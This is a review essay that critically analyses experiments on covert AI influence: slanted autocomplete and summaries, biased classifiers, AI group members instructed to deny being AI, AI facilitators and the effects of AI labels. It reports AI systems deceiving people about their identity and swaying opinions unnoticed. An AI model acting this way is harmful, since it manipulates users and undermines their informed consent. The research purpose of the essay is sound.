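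Jakesch and colleagues had offered a different argument that more than persuasion was involved. Their writers leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, rather than drifting towards it as the arguments built up. This is weak evidence, because someone can accept a slanted first sentence before her opinion has changed. Jakesch and colleagues also cited people's unawareness as a sign that the influence was partly subconscious, but people can think consciously about each suggestion without noticing that the suggestions are one-sided.

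### Summaries that arrive before the reviews

A slanted AI can also sway people who only read its output. Wang and colleagues took Amazon's AI summaries of the reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some rubbish bags, and edited each into a positive and a negative version covering the same features. Participants also read four reviews, either all positive or all negative, and rated each product on a five-point scale at each stage.

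The order in which people read the summary and the reviews mattered most. Based on the researchers' reported coefficients, a negative summary lowered a typical rating by about 1.5 points if people read it before the reviews, but by only 0.6 if they read it afterwards. Positive summaries raised ratings by about 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively, perhaps because the sellers' descriptions had already made a good impression and left little room for improvement. The reviews influenced people about equally whether they came first or second, and could overturn an impression made by a summary. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

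Participants also ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6 per cent of cases, while the researchers report that it had the larger effect in 27 to 28 per cent. They conclude that summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them higher. That ratio is rough, because the researchers also give 28 per cent as the share of cases in which people *wrongly* ranked the reviews higher, which excludes cases in which people rightly ranked the summary higher. If all the percentages refer to the same set of cases, the summary had the larger effect in about 38 per cent of them.

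A larger problem is that the researchers measured influence by the change in a rating straight after each source. A shopper might read a damning summary of the camera, lower her rating, and then read four damning reviews that leave it unchanged. By this measure, only the summary influenced her. Yet the reviews would have lowered her rating just as far if she had seen them first, and she may reasonably find them more helpful because they explain what went wrong. Ranking them above the summary would then wrongly count as a failure to recognise the AI's influence.

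People did have some sense of what had influenced them. For each source, a higher ranking went with a larger measured effect, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.25. This is well short of accurate self-knowledge, but the correlations were about the same for summaries as for reviews, so people did not seem to find it especially hard to tell when an AI had influenced them.

### Picking up a bias from bare answers

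*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a series of experiments in which the AI gave people no arguments to weigh. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers. It exaggerated the bias, classing 65 per cent of new sets as more sad.

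Next, a new group of 50 people judged 300 sets with the program's help. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the program's, and could then change their own. Over the course of the experiment, they picked up the program's bias even in their first answers, of which about 51 per cent were "more sad" in the first block of trials and 61 per cent in the last.

Knowing that the answers came from an AI did not protect participants from its bias. When the program disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33 per cent of the time if they had been told truthfully that it was an AI, but only 17 per cent if they had been told it was another person. Glickman and Sharot point out that it is perfectly rational to follow an adviser you have reason to think is better than you, even if you end up learning its errors.

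In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Each person worked in turn with a program that was always correct, one that overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and one that made random errors. The biased program raised people's estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up. When asked about the programs' influence, people said the accurate one had affected them more than the biased one, although the researchers calculated that the two effects were equally large.

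That calculation treats a gain in accuracy and a gain in bias as if they were the same. People may also have understood "influence" as how much they had chosen to rely on each program, since on every round they had to divide the weight between its answer and their own. And a drift of 2 points is hard to notice when people's unaided estimates are off by about 15 points on average. The experiment gives good evidence that people can absorb a bias without noticing. Glickman and Sharot also write in their abstract that being unaware made people more susceptible, but comparing how people rated three programs cannot show that.

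### People who felt the influence and moved anyway

Participants in the personalisation experiment, *Annie, Are You Okay?*, did notice the chatbot's slant. The researchers asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as investments, discuss them with a chatbot and then rank them again. They had chosen the companies so that any order was defensible. The chatbot argued for an order that the researchers had fixed in advance, regardless of the participant's views, and presented it as its own judgement. The screen showed the chatbot's ranking next to the participant's, so people could see which order it was arguing for, but not that the researchers had chosen that order.

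For half the participants, the chatbot tied its case to their circumstances, such as their job, age, income and values. It used the same facts about the companies and made recommendations in the same way for everyone, but 59.2 per cent of the people who received personalised arguments changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others. They also felt more influenced, with a rating of 5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 for the others. Their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness did not detectably change. Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, and personalisation made no detectable difference to how far those ratings moved towards the chatbot's ranking.

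The researchers sum this up in a heading, "Recognizing Influence Is Not Resisting It". Their experiment doesn't show whether people recognized the influence early enough to resist it. People rated the influence after they had ranked the companies again, so some may have inferred it from the change in their own rankings. Others may have noticed the tailoring at once and thought that an argument about their own retirement was worth following. To find out whether recognition helps, researchers would have to prompt some people, but not others, to think about the influence before their second ranking.

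The experiment is also a counterexample to any general claim that people cannot tell when an AI has moved them. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones and tended to move further, though the difference in movement was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The measure of felt influence was better than most because it combined ratings of three statements about one specific decision, which people gave just after deciding, with the conversation still in view.

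### Could the people who said "no" have been right?

The writing experiments rely much more heavily on much weaker questions. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people calling social media good by 10 percentage points. That could happen if only 10 people in every 100 changed their minds, and between 20 and 34 in every 100 said the assistant had influenced them. So everyone whose opinion moved may have known it, and everyone who denied any influence may have been right. The same is true of the larger shift in 2026. If a quarter of the writers had moved two points each, the average would have moved by half a point, and the other three-quarters could have truthfully said that the assistant had not affected them.

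The second 2026 experiment recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand, so it does not depend on their memory. That makes it the best place to check, by comparing each person's answer with their change of opinion. Some opinions would still have drifted for other reasons, so the researchers would need to estimate that drift from the people who wrote without help.

The wording of the questions adds to the doubt. One question combined whether the suggestions were reasonable with whether they were balanced, and another combined whether the assistant changed the writer's argument with whether it changed her thinking, though the answers to the two parts could differ. The suggestions were also not always slanted. Jakesch and colleagues had independent raters check a sample, and 86 per cent of the complete sentences the assistant proposed supported the intended side. When it finished a sentence the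 writer had begun, only 62 per cent of its suggestions did, and another 19 per cent supported both sides. Someone who mostly let it finish her sentences would have seen a fairly mixed set of suggestions, and would not have been far wrong to call them balanced.

Researchers could better test this by asking people which side the assistant favoured, and asking the same of people who had used a neutral one, to see how often they report a slant that isn't there. The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues came closer by having people name the favoured products, and most had still noticed nothing. That makes it more likely that many writers really missed the slant, though it can't show how many.

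### Whether noticing the slant helps

Writers who disagreed with the 2023 assistant reported its slant three times as often as those who agreed, and they accepted fewer of its suggestions. Disagreement alone could explain both differences, so they don't show that noticing the slant protected these writers from its influence.

The randomised warnings of 2026 avoid this problem, but warning people of a bias does not guarantee that they will see it. A warned writer may look out for something outrageous, find only sensible sentences about the Eighth Amendment, and decide that the warning does not apply to her. If most people reacted this way, the experiment shows that the warning failed to make them aware of the slant, but not whether awareness would have helped. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that flatter their users,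 is more discouraging because its labels changed how people saw the AI without changing its influence on them. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside each slanted suggestion, when the writer is deciding what to do with it.

### Guessing the aim, and how long the shifts last

Participants who work out what an experiment is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they thought the purpose was, and only about 14 per cent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The researchers had also avoided asking for people's overall opinion directly after the writing task. They added that most participants had not noticed the slant or its influence. This is reassuring only to the extent that the awareness questions identified those who had noticed, since people who noticed the slant but did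 not report it could also have given the answers they thought were wanted.

The other experiments vary in how exposed they are to this. Asking shoppers to rate the same camera three times, with new information each time, practically invites them to change their rating. The investors could see that the chatbot was pushing them to change theirs, but they could see this with or without personalisation, so it does not easily explain the difference between the groups. In the face-judging experiment, people trying to be obliging would have had to imitate the program's bias on sets it had not yet answered, which is unlikely.

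Much less is known about how long any of these shifts last. The researchers measured all of them in the same session as the AI's influence or soon after, and the investors' choices were hypothetical. Jakesch and colleagues thought that the shift they found was "likely transient, inconsequential", and sent participants an explanation of the study with a balanced overview of the arguments about social media. Some changes of mind after talking to an AI do last. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites an experiment in which tailored conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. But those people were openly arguing about the belief in question, which is very different from glancing at a suggested sentence.

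Repeated exposure could matter more than how long the effect of any single exposure lasts. In both of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, people became more biased the longer they worked with a biased program, although only within one sitting. People use autocomplete every day, and millions of them may use the same model. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Autocomplete could do that only if its effect lasted until polling day or people kept seeing its suggestions, and only if it changed votes as well as answers on a five-point scale.

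## Experiments that place undisclosed AI in human groups

The people in those experiments at least knew that they were using an AI. In a text chat between strangers, people can mistake an AI for another human participant, and they then lack identity awareness too. Yan and colleagues studied this situation with 905 adults they recruited online in August and September 2025.

### Ten minutes with Kevin, Stuart and Bob

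The researchers formed 572 groups of three, named the members Kevin, Stuart and Bob, and let them chat for ten minutes. Some groups were all human, and the others included one or two AI members. Participants had agreed to a study of online collaboration, and the researchers disclosed the AI only in a debriefing at the end.

Each group worked on one of three tasks. In the analytical task, they imagined their plane had crashed in a frozen wilderness and ranked twelve salvaged items by how much each would help them survive. In the ethical task, they decided whether a driverless car should kill its one passenger, kill ten pedestrians or choose at random. In the creative task, they invented a film plot about the world's first artificial general intelligence. Everyone also did the task alone before and after the chat, so the researchers could see how much each person improved.

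Each AI member played one of two characters. The supportive one praised ideas, asked for other people's views and tried to build agreement. The contrarian one questioned or dismissed what others proposed. Both wrote short, casual messages with occasional spelling mistakes. If anyone asked whether they were AI, they had instructions to deflect with something like "lol, nope, just me here". Software checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had the AI post a message half the time, but never more than three in a row.

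Yan and colleagues describe both characters as constructive, but they instructed the contrarian to be "blunt, abrupt, mildly dismissive" and to occasionally write things like "whatever" or "idc" (I don't care). The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of disagreement from those of rudeness.

### What the AI members changed

After the chat, participants rated their satisfaction with the teamwork and answered seven questions about psychological safety, the sense that group members can speak up or make a mistake without others holding it against them. Two raters who did not know which groups contained AI scored each chat on how well the members shared ideas, responded to one another and made progress.

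The table gives the main differences from all-human groups, in standard deviations.

| Task | Safety, one contrarian AI | Safety, two contrarian AIs | Discussion quality, one contrarian AI | Discussion quality, one supportive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | −0.67 | −0.88 | −0.86 | +0.59 |
| Ethical | −0.07 | −0.58 | −0.12 | +0.66 |
| Analytical | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.04 | +0.73 |

The paper's headline figures come from the creative task, where median safety, on a scale from 7 to 49, was 35 in groups with one contrarian AI and about 40 in groups with supportive AI. Yan and colleagues conclude that contrarian AI reliably reduced both safety and discussion quality across the three tasks. But a single contrarian made almost no difference to either measure in the ethical task, or to discussion quality in the analytical task. These differences between tasks were not significant after correction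 for multiple comparisons, so chance may explain some of them. Supportive AI did not significantly change safety, and no effect on satisfaction remained significant after correction.

The discussion scores are weaker evidence of influence than they look. The raters did not know which members were AI, so they must have scored the AI's messages too. On their scale, the lowest mark for engagement was for chats in which members ignored or dismissed ideas, and the researchers had instructed the contrarian to dismiss ideas. A group's score could therefore fall even if the people in it wrote what they would have written anyway. The safety ratings do not have this problem, because they came from the human members.

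Yan and colleagues then used software that counts different kinds of words to check whether the AI's wording explained the results. The contrarian used less positive emotional language, which statistically accounted for part of the drop in discussion scores. Word counts explained little of the drop in safety, so the researchers suggest that factors such as timing and turn-taking may have been responsible. That is possible, but both characters posted on the same schedule. A word count also cannot distinguish a "whatever" that dismisses somebody's idea from a harmless one, so rudeness could still be the reason.

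### Better answers with a contrarian

The contrarian AI's one apparent benefit was in the analytical task, where people who worked with one contrarian AI and another person improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. Yan and colleagues connect this to research showing that dissent can improve a group's thinking, especially on problems with a demonstrable answer.

The AI may also have known the answer. The task is a version of an exercise with an expert ranking from a 1987 textbook, which a language model could have learned in training. The ranking is hard to guess. It puts a lighter without fluid first, because its spark can still start a fire, and the map last. People in every kind of group with AI members improved more than people in all-human groups, by between 0.39 and 0.85 standard deviations. After correction, only the differences for groups with a single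 contrarian AI and groups with two supportive AIs (0.62) were significant.

Comparing one contrarian AI with one supportive AI is a better test of whether dissent helps, since both could draw on the same knowledge. People with the contrarian AI improved by 0.46 standard deviations more than people with the supportive one, but the difference was not significant after correction, so the experiment does not establish whether dissent helped.

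### Few people spotted the AI

When asked at the end, participants correctly identified AI members 30.8 per cent of the time, but they mistook humans for AI 27.6 per cent of the time. Many of the correct answers were therefore probably guesses. If participants recognised some of the AI members and answered "AI" 27.6 per cent of the time for all other teammates, they would have had to recognise only about 4 per cent of the AI members to reach 30.8 per cent.

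Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, reanalysed the answers of 786 of these people. They estimated that participants did very slightly better than chance, though the margin of error just included chance. Neither the task nor the AI's character made a clear difference, and people who knew more about AI did no better.

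The AI members did write differently from the humans, with fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. A statistical model used features like these to identify the AI in 95.3 per cent of the groups with one AI and two humans, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly or sounded scripted, but these were poor signs of AI. The researchers had trained the model on chats with the AI members labelled, whereas participants had a single chat and no feedback, so people might do much better with similar practice.

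Other researchers have hidden AI in groups in much the same way. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), they told 224 students that they would work with "two other online students", then put an AI into about two-thirds of the groups. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), most participants did not recognise AI teammates that posted on the same kind of irregular schedule. It is fairly clear that people often miss an AI in a short text chat when they have no reason to expect one. It is less clear whether they would miss it over weeks of working together.

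### The social blindspot

Yan and colleagues call the gap between influence and awareness the "social blindspot", by analogy with the bias blind spot, in which people overlook bias in their own judgement. The analogy is loose, because these participants overlooked what kind of teammate they had.

Participants noticed how the AI teammate behaved. In the reanalysis, they rated contrarian AIs 4.25 out of 7 for creating conflict and supportive AIs 2.51. They also trusted contrarian AIs less, with an average rating of 4.87 out of 7, against 5.57 for supportive AIs and 5.47 for human teammates. Participants who felt unsafe with a contrarian AI may therefore have known why without knowing that the teammate was a program.

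The gains in the analytical task are more likely to reflect unnoticed influence, because someone can adopt a better ranking without remembering who suggested it. But the researchers did not ask participants where their improved answers came from.

### How the detection index works

To find out whether recognising the AI mattered, Yan and colleagues used their detection index, which adds the share of AI teammates a person got right to the share of human teammates she got right, and subtracts one. To avoid dividing by zero when someone had no AI teammates, or no human ones, they calculated each share as:

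(number identified correctly + 0.5) ÷ (number of teammates of that kind + 1)

Suppose Anna has one AI and one human teammate, and identifies both correctly. Each share is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, so she scores 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. This is the highest possible score for someone with one teammate of each kind, although the paper describes the index as running from −1 to 1. If she gets both wrong, or answers "not sure" about both, each share is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25, and she scores −0.5.

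As a side effect, the adjustment makes scores depend on the mix of humans and AIs in the group as well as on skill. Suppose Ben assumes everyone he meets online is human. In an all-human group he scores 0.33, the maximum there. With one AI and one human teammate he scores 0, and with two AI teammates he scores −0.33. He shows no skill at telling AIs from humans in any of these groups, and his score falls only because his assumption is wrong about more of his teammates.

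A high score also means different things in different groups. People in an all-human group score well by trusting that their teammates are human, while people with two AI teammates score well by suspecting that they are AI. Someone who finds a group unpleasant may be more inclined to suspect AI, which would lower her score in an all-human group and raise it in a group with two AIs. This makes any analysis that treats the index as one ability across all groups hard to interpret.

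### Does the influence depend on recognition?

Yan and colleagues conclude that the AI's influence was largely independent of whether people recognised it. They offer two analyses in support.

First, they added the index to their statistical model to adjust for differences in how well people had detected the AI. The drop in safety with one contrarian AI in the creative task stayed at 0.67 standard deviations. This suggests that the contrarian did not lower safety merely by being easier or harder to spot. But the adjustment assumes that the drop was equally large for people who recognised the AI and people who didn't, so it cannot show whether that is true.

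The second analysis tested that assumption, and the result counts against the researchers' conclusion. Differences between groups in safety and satisfaction varied with the index, but no such variation was detected in discussion quality or individual performance. Safety is also the outcome with the clearest evidence that the AI affected people at all.

It is unclear whether recognising the AI weakened or strengthened its effect. Yan and colleagues report that people felt safer with a supportive AI than with a contrarian one, at both low and high detection scores, but the figures behind this cannot be right. The reported difference is 38.8 points in all three tasks and at both detection levels, on a scale only 42 points wide, even though the medians in the creative task were about 5 points apart. The number looks more like an average safety rating than a difference between two groups.

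Correct figures would not settle the question either. So few people recognised the AI that comparing high and low scorers mostly means comparing lucky and unlucky guessers. Participants also answered after the chat, so their feelings about a teammate may have shaped their guesses, rather than the other way round.

The experiment shows that an AI can affect how people feel in a group when hardly any of them know it is there. It cannot show what would have happened if they had known, because the researchers told none of the groups about the AI. Yan and colleagues nevertheless write that disclosure alone is insufficient. They may be right, but a "whatever" could hurt less if people knew it came from a program, or people might resent having to work with the program and like the group even less.

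To find out whether knowing about an AI changes its influence on a group, researchers would have to randomly choose which groups to tell, as experimenters have done with bots in cooperation games. They could also tell some all-human groups that one member might be an AI, which would show how much of any change came from the suspicion itself.

### Groups that know an AI is present

In some group experiments, people know about the AI. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 879 participants help decide how to divide 7,200 dollars among nine real charities. Participants worked in groups of three and considered three charities at a time. Each person proposed a split, discussed it with the group for five minutes and then gave a final split. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over where the money went.

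The researchers told participants whenever an AI was present. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, each group had one round without AI and two with an AI facilitator. One facilitator mainly summarised the discussion. The other watched for problems, such as hasty agreement or a member who had gone quiet, and responded with a question. The researchers instructed both to stay neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

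Neither AI facilitator significantly increased agreement, but some charities received different amounts when one was present. The Global Fund for Women's share of the money was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that watched for trouble than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the AI often repeated splits that members had proposed, which could make one person's unusual figure look like a natural starting point for everyone.

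If so, disclosing the AI did not prevent it from influencing the outcome. Disclosing its purpose would hardly have helped either, since nobody intended to take money away from a women's charity. At most, the researchers could have warned people that summaries can sway a discussion, without knowing in advance which way.

The 5.5-point figure makes these shifts look better established than they are. Parisi and colleagues had not planned to look for them. They compared final splits with and without AI, rather than how far each person's split had moved during the chat, so part of the gap may have existed before the facilitator wrote anything. If their test counted each person separately, it also overstated the certainty, because the three people in a group had just agreed on a split and their answers were not independent. The experiment had no groups with a hidden facilitator, so it cannot show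 whether knowing about the AI reduced its influence.

According to the paper's abstract, participants also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI steered them, but the survey had no question about trust. Participants tended to prefer the rounds with a facilitator. However, their average satisfaction after each round was 4.5 out of 5 with or without an AI, and their sense of being heard was 4.4 with a facilitator and 4.5 without.

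Many participants said they liked the AI facilitators for making sure everyone had a say, but the number of messages still varied between members about as much as it did without AI. Participants may have meant that the facilitator acknowledged what they said, a real benefit that message counts would miss. If they meant that it drew out quieter members, they were probably mistaken. They knew an AI was there, but they could not tell from liking what it did that it might also be changing where the money went.

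### Several AI agents at once

AI agents can also influence people more when there are several of them. In one experiment, people discussed social issues with either one agent or several. Those who talked with several felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the agents' position, even though the content was the same.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people from Britain and the United States discuss a factual claim and a question of values with three AI agents, over four rounds of chat each. All three agents opposed some participants throughout. For others, one agent opposed them and two took their side. In a third version, the discussion started the same way, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other in the last two rounds.

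On factual claims, people changed their opinions soonest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. When the agents changed sides one by one, people's confidence rose later in the discussion, perhaps because each switch seemed like new evidence. Lee and Lee attribute these patterns to the pattern of agreement among the agents rather than what they said. But three opponents can make more arguments than one, and the experiment did not test one agent making as many arguments as three.

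Some participants resisted when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted. They often concluded that the agents were working together, and held more firmly to their original opinion. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and paid more attention to the one that disagreed, because it seemed to be thinking for itself.

These people had a point. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely at first, and each of three advisers is right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisers reach their answers independently and all agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing, and they are still right 70 per cent of the time.

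An identity label might be more informative in a group than in a one-to-one chat, because the weight of a majority's opinion depends a great deal on whether its members formed their views separately. The label would need to include more than "AI", though, because two agents built on different models may be more independent than two people who read the same newspaper.

In one-third of the group types in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, one participant worked with two AI members who played the same character. People's sense of safety fell further with two contrarians than with one in all three tasks, although the groups with two also had one fewer human. A participant whose ideas were dismissed by both teammates would have taken this as the opinion of two people, when both were AIs following the same instructions.

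## Experiments that tell some people the source is an AI

Yan and colleagues told none of their groups about the AI. Other researchers have told some randomly chosen participants, but mostly in studies of written arguments and one-to-one chats rather than groups.

### One message, three labels

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans. In July 2024, each person rated their support for a policy position from 0 to 100, read a message of about 100 words defending it, and rated their support again. GPT-4o wrote the messages, which argued for paying college athletes, for making social media platforms liable for harmful posts, against geoengineering, or against drug imports. The researchers corrected factual errors by hand and chose topics on which few people hold firm views,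 so that the messages had a chance to persuade.

Everyone with the same topic read the same message. The researchers told about a third of participants that it came from an expert AI model, told another third that it came from a human policy expert, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. To make these claims convincing, they said they had collected several opinions, and they asked people to pick one by number.

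In the 2025 preprint, support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, but the differences between these groups were not significant. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people found the message or how willing they were to share it.

Compared with no label, the AI label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the message's effect (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96 points). Compared with the human label, it could have removed up to about a quarter (−2.89 to 0.80). *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), published by Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, refers to labels' "inability to affect persuasiveness", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

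The researchers report that 92 per cent of people who were shown a label believed it. That figure seems to include people who said they had not wondered about the author until asked, so fewer may have actively believed it. When the researchers dropped the 86 people who failed this check, the human label's lead over the AI label grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, just short of significance (p = 0.063).

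That larger gap is hard to interpret because the researchers dropped 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. Judging from the reported coefficients, the 57 had moved about 5 points less than the rest of their group. Suspecting an AI may have made the message less persuasive to them, or people who found the message weak may have been more likely to doubt that an expert wrote it. Either way, removing them raises the human-label average, while similar people remain in the AI-label group.

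The wording of the labels also matters. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human author as experts. A reader who distrusts machines might make an exception for an "expert AI model", so a plain "AI-generated" label could have a larger effect. Older participants responded 3.13 points less to the AI label than to the human one, although the paper's abstract describes the results as holding across age groups.

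The survey reminded people of their first rating when they gave their second, so anyone who changed it could see that they were doing so. This gave them a basic kind of influence awareness, so the experiment did not test unnoticed influence. Most people shown the AI label also had identity awareness, yet their ratings moved about as far as everyone else's.

### A chatbot or an expert?

People have more time to react to the source in a conversation than in a short message. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief with facts and evidence over two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert",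 without saying that the expert was human. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone.

Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the description of the partner nor the partner's tone made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, and that a human who could gather and present facts as well as the AI should be just as persuasive.

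They also report that the data favour a model without label or tone effects by about 518,000 to 1. That model leaves out six terms at once (the label, the tone, and every combination of these with each other and with the type of belief), so the ratio does not measure the evidence against the label alone. If each term contributed equally, the odds against any one of them would be about 9 to 1.

It is also unclear how many people took "expert" to mean a human. In comments at the end, 45 per cent of that group wrote as if their partner had been human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If only half of a group believes something, a comparison of group averages shows only half of the belief's effect. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI did not change the result, but that comparison has the same weakness as the one Gallegos and colleagues made after dropping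 doubters.

A later experiment used much the same method and reached the opposite result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 British and American participants who had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and each believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. A control group discussed the fire service with a chatbot. The others debated their theory with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. The researchers described it to them as either an AI or a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. To support the deception, they added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

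Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a person. The researchers had expected people to be more open with a machine, because losing an argument to one is less embarrassing. People also rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom, which fits Brehm's theory of reactance. They gave these ratings after the debate, though, so some may have called the AI biased because it had just argued against something they believed.

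Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. That was almost a third of those who received the human label, going by the reported group sizes. The researchers acknowledge that this may have left the most gullible participants in that group, while the AI-label group still included people who would have seen through the deception. Including the 87 would shrink the gap from about 6 points to 4 if they moved as far as people who knew about the AI, and to less than 2 if they did not move at all.

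To explain the remaining difference, Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that the public has grown warier of chatbots since Boissin and colleagues collected their data. Neither experiment varied the topic or the year, so both explanations are guesses.

The experiments may simply disagree less than they appear to. If thinking the partner is human adds 6 points, and between 45 and 79 per cent of Boissin's "expert" group thought so, the two groups would differ by between 2.7 and 4.7 points. Boissin and colleagues' comparison of belief types had a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. If their comparison of the two groups was about as precise, they could easily have missed a difference near 2.7 points, though probably not one near 4.7.

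### What people's guesses cannot show

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did not tell participants whether their opponent was a person or an AI. They matched 900 Americans with either another participant or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned sides at random and measured agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details.

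GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than a human opponent, with 81 per cent higher odds of greater agreement afterwards. The researchers originally reported that it was also more persuasive than GPT-4 without the details, but an *Author Correction* (2026) changed this to a non-significant difference (p = 0.07).

At the end, they asked people whether they had debated a human or an AI. About three in four of those who had faced GPT-4 correctly said it was an AI, but those who had faced a human did no better than chance. People who believed they had faced an AI had 37 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent. This does not establish that knowing about an AI makes people more open to it, which would be the reverse of what Ballot and colleagues found.

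Salvi and colleagues warn against this conclusion because they randomly assigned people's opponents, but not their beliefs about whether those opponents were AI. Someone who thought she was losing to a machine may have found it easier to concede because no person would enjoy the victory. Or she may have been persuaded first and then decided that only an AI could have argued so well. Both explanations are possible because people again gave their guesses only afterwards.

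The same thing can also lead people both to believe their opponent is an AI and to change their minds. GPT-4 used more analytical language than the human debaters, which could have made it both more convincing and easier to spot. Based on the reported rates, about half of the people who guessed "AI" had faced one, compared with about a quarter of those who guessed "human". Anyone comparing the two groups has to allow for this difference in opponents.

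Adding people's beliefs about who they were debating to the statistical model reduced the advantage of GPT-4 with personal details only slightly, from 81 to 70 per cent higher odds. This suggests that its success did not depend mainly on those beliefs. But to measure the effect of knowing, the researchers would have to tell a random half of GPT-4's opponents at the start that they were debating an AI, and they propose something similar for future work.

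### Labels that make people trust a text less

People don't ignore AI labels, even if the labels rarely change their opinions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a note at the end naming ChatGPT as the author. Most experiments of this kind use volunteers from paid survey websites, but this one used a random sample of the population.

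The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy. Based on the reported p-value, the data fit poorly with a fall in support of more than about 0.11 points.

Unfamiliarity with AI may explain part of the distrust. When the researchers ran the survey in mid-2024, about half of those they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. They first gave a random half of participants a short explanation of it, and in that group the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy much less. Their figures imply a drop of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. If unfamiliarity is part of the cause, the penalty may fade as people get used to AI.

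People also seem to infer more from a label than it states. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that the label lowered people's opinion of headlines even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. They attribute this to readers assuming that an AI had done the whole job. The labels did not reduce people's trust in news or journalists in general.

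Reviews of this research differ on how common the penalty is. Kim, Lee and Park combined the results of 31 studies of news in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* and found that an AI label slightly but significantly lowered the credibility of both the source and the message. But *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (2026), a review of 47 studies, found no consistent penalty. Of the 28 studies with a clear result on credibility, most found no effect or one that depended on circumstances.

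Both reviews could be right, because the second counted results rather than averaging them. If a label lowers credibility by a tenth of a standard deviation, a study with 100 people in each group has about an 11 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. Most such studies would report no effect, but averaging their results could still reveal one. However, the average will exaggerate the effect if researchers tend not to publish null results.

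Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when a human had actually written the article. Perhaps readers of AI-written articles already suspected an AI, so the label gave them less new information. Differences between the studies could also explain the larger penalty.

Distrust of AI-labelled content does not always fall mainly on false claims, where it would be useful. In a 2026 study from China, 433 people rated the credibility of short science posts about health and food, some true and some false, with or without a red notice that software had detected AI-generated content. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false ones by about 0.7. People found the true posts clearly more credible than the false ones when there was no notice, but could barely tell them apart when there was one.

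The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results. They later suggested that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, and as cold, which makes explanations less believable. The study used only eight posts and no earlier study had found anything similar, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Still, it shows why a fall in average credibility is a poor measure of whether a label helps people, because they need to become more sceptical of the texts that deserve it.

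### Less trust, same effect

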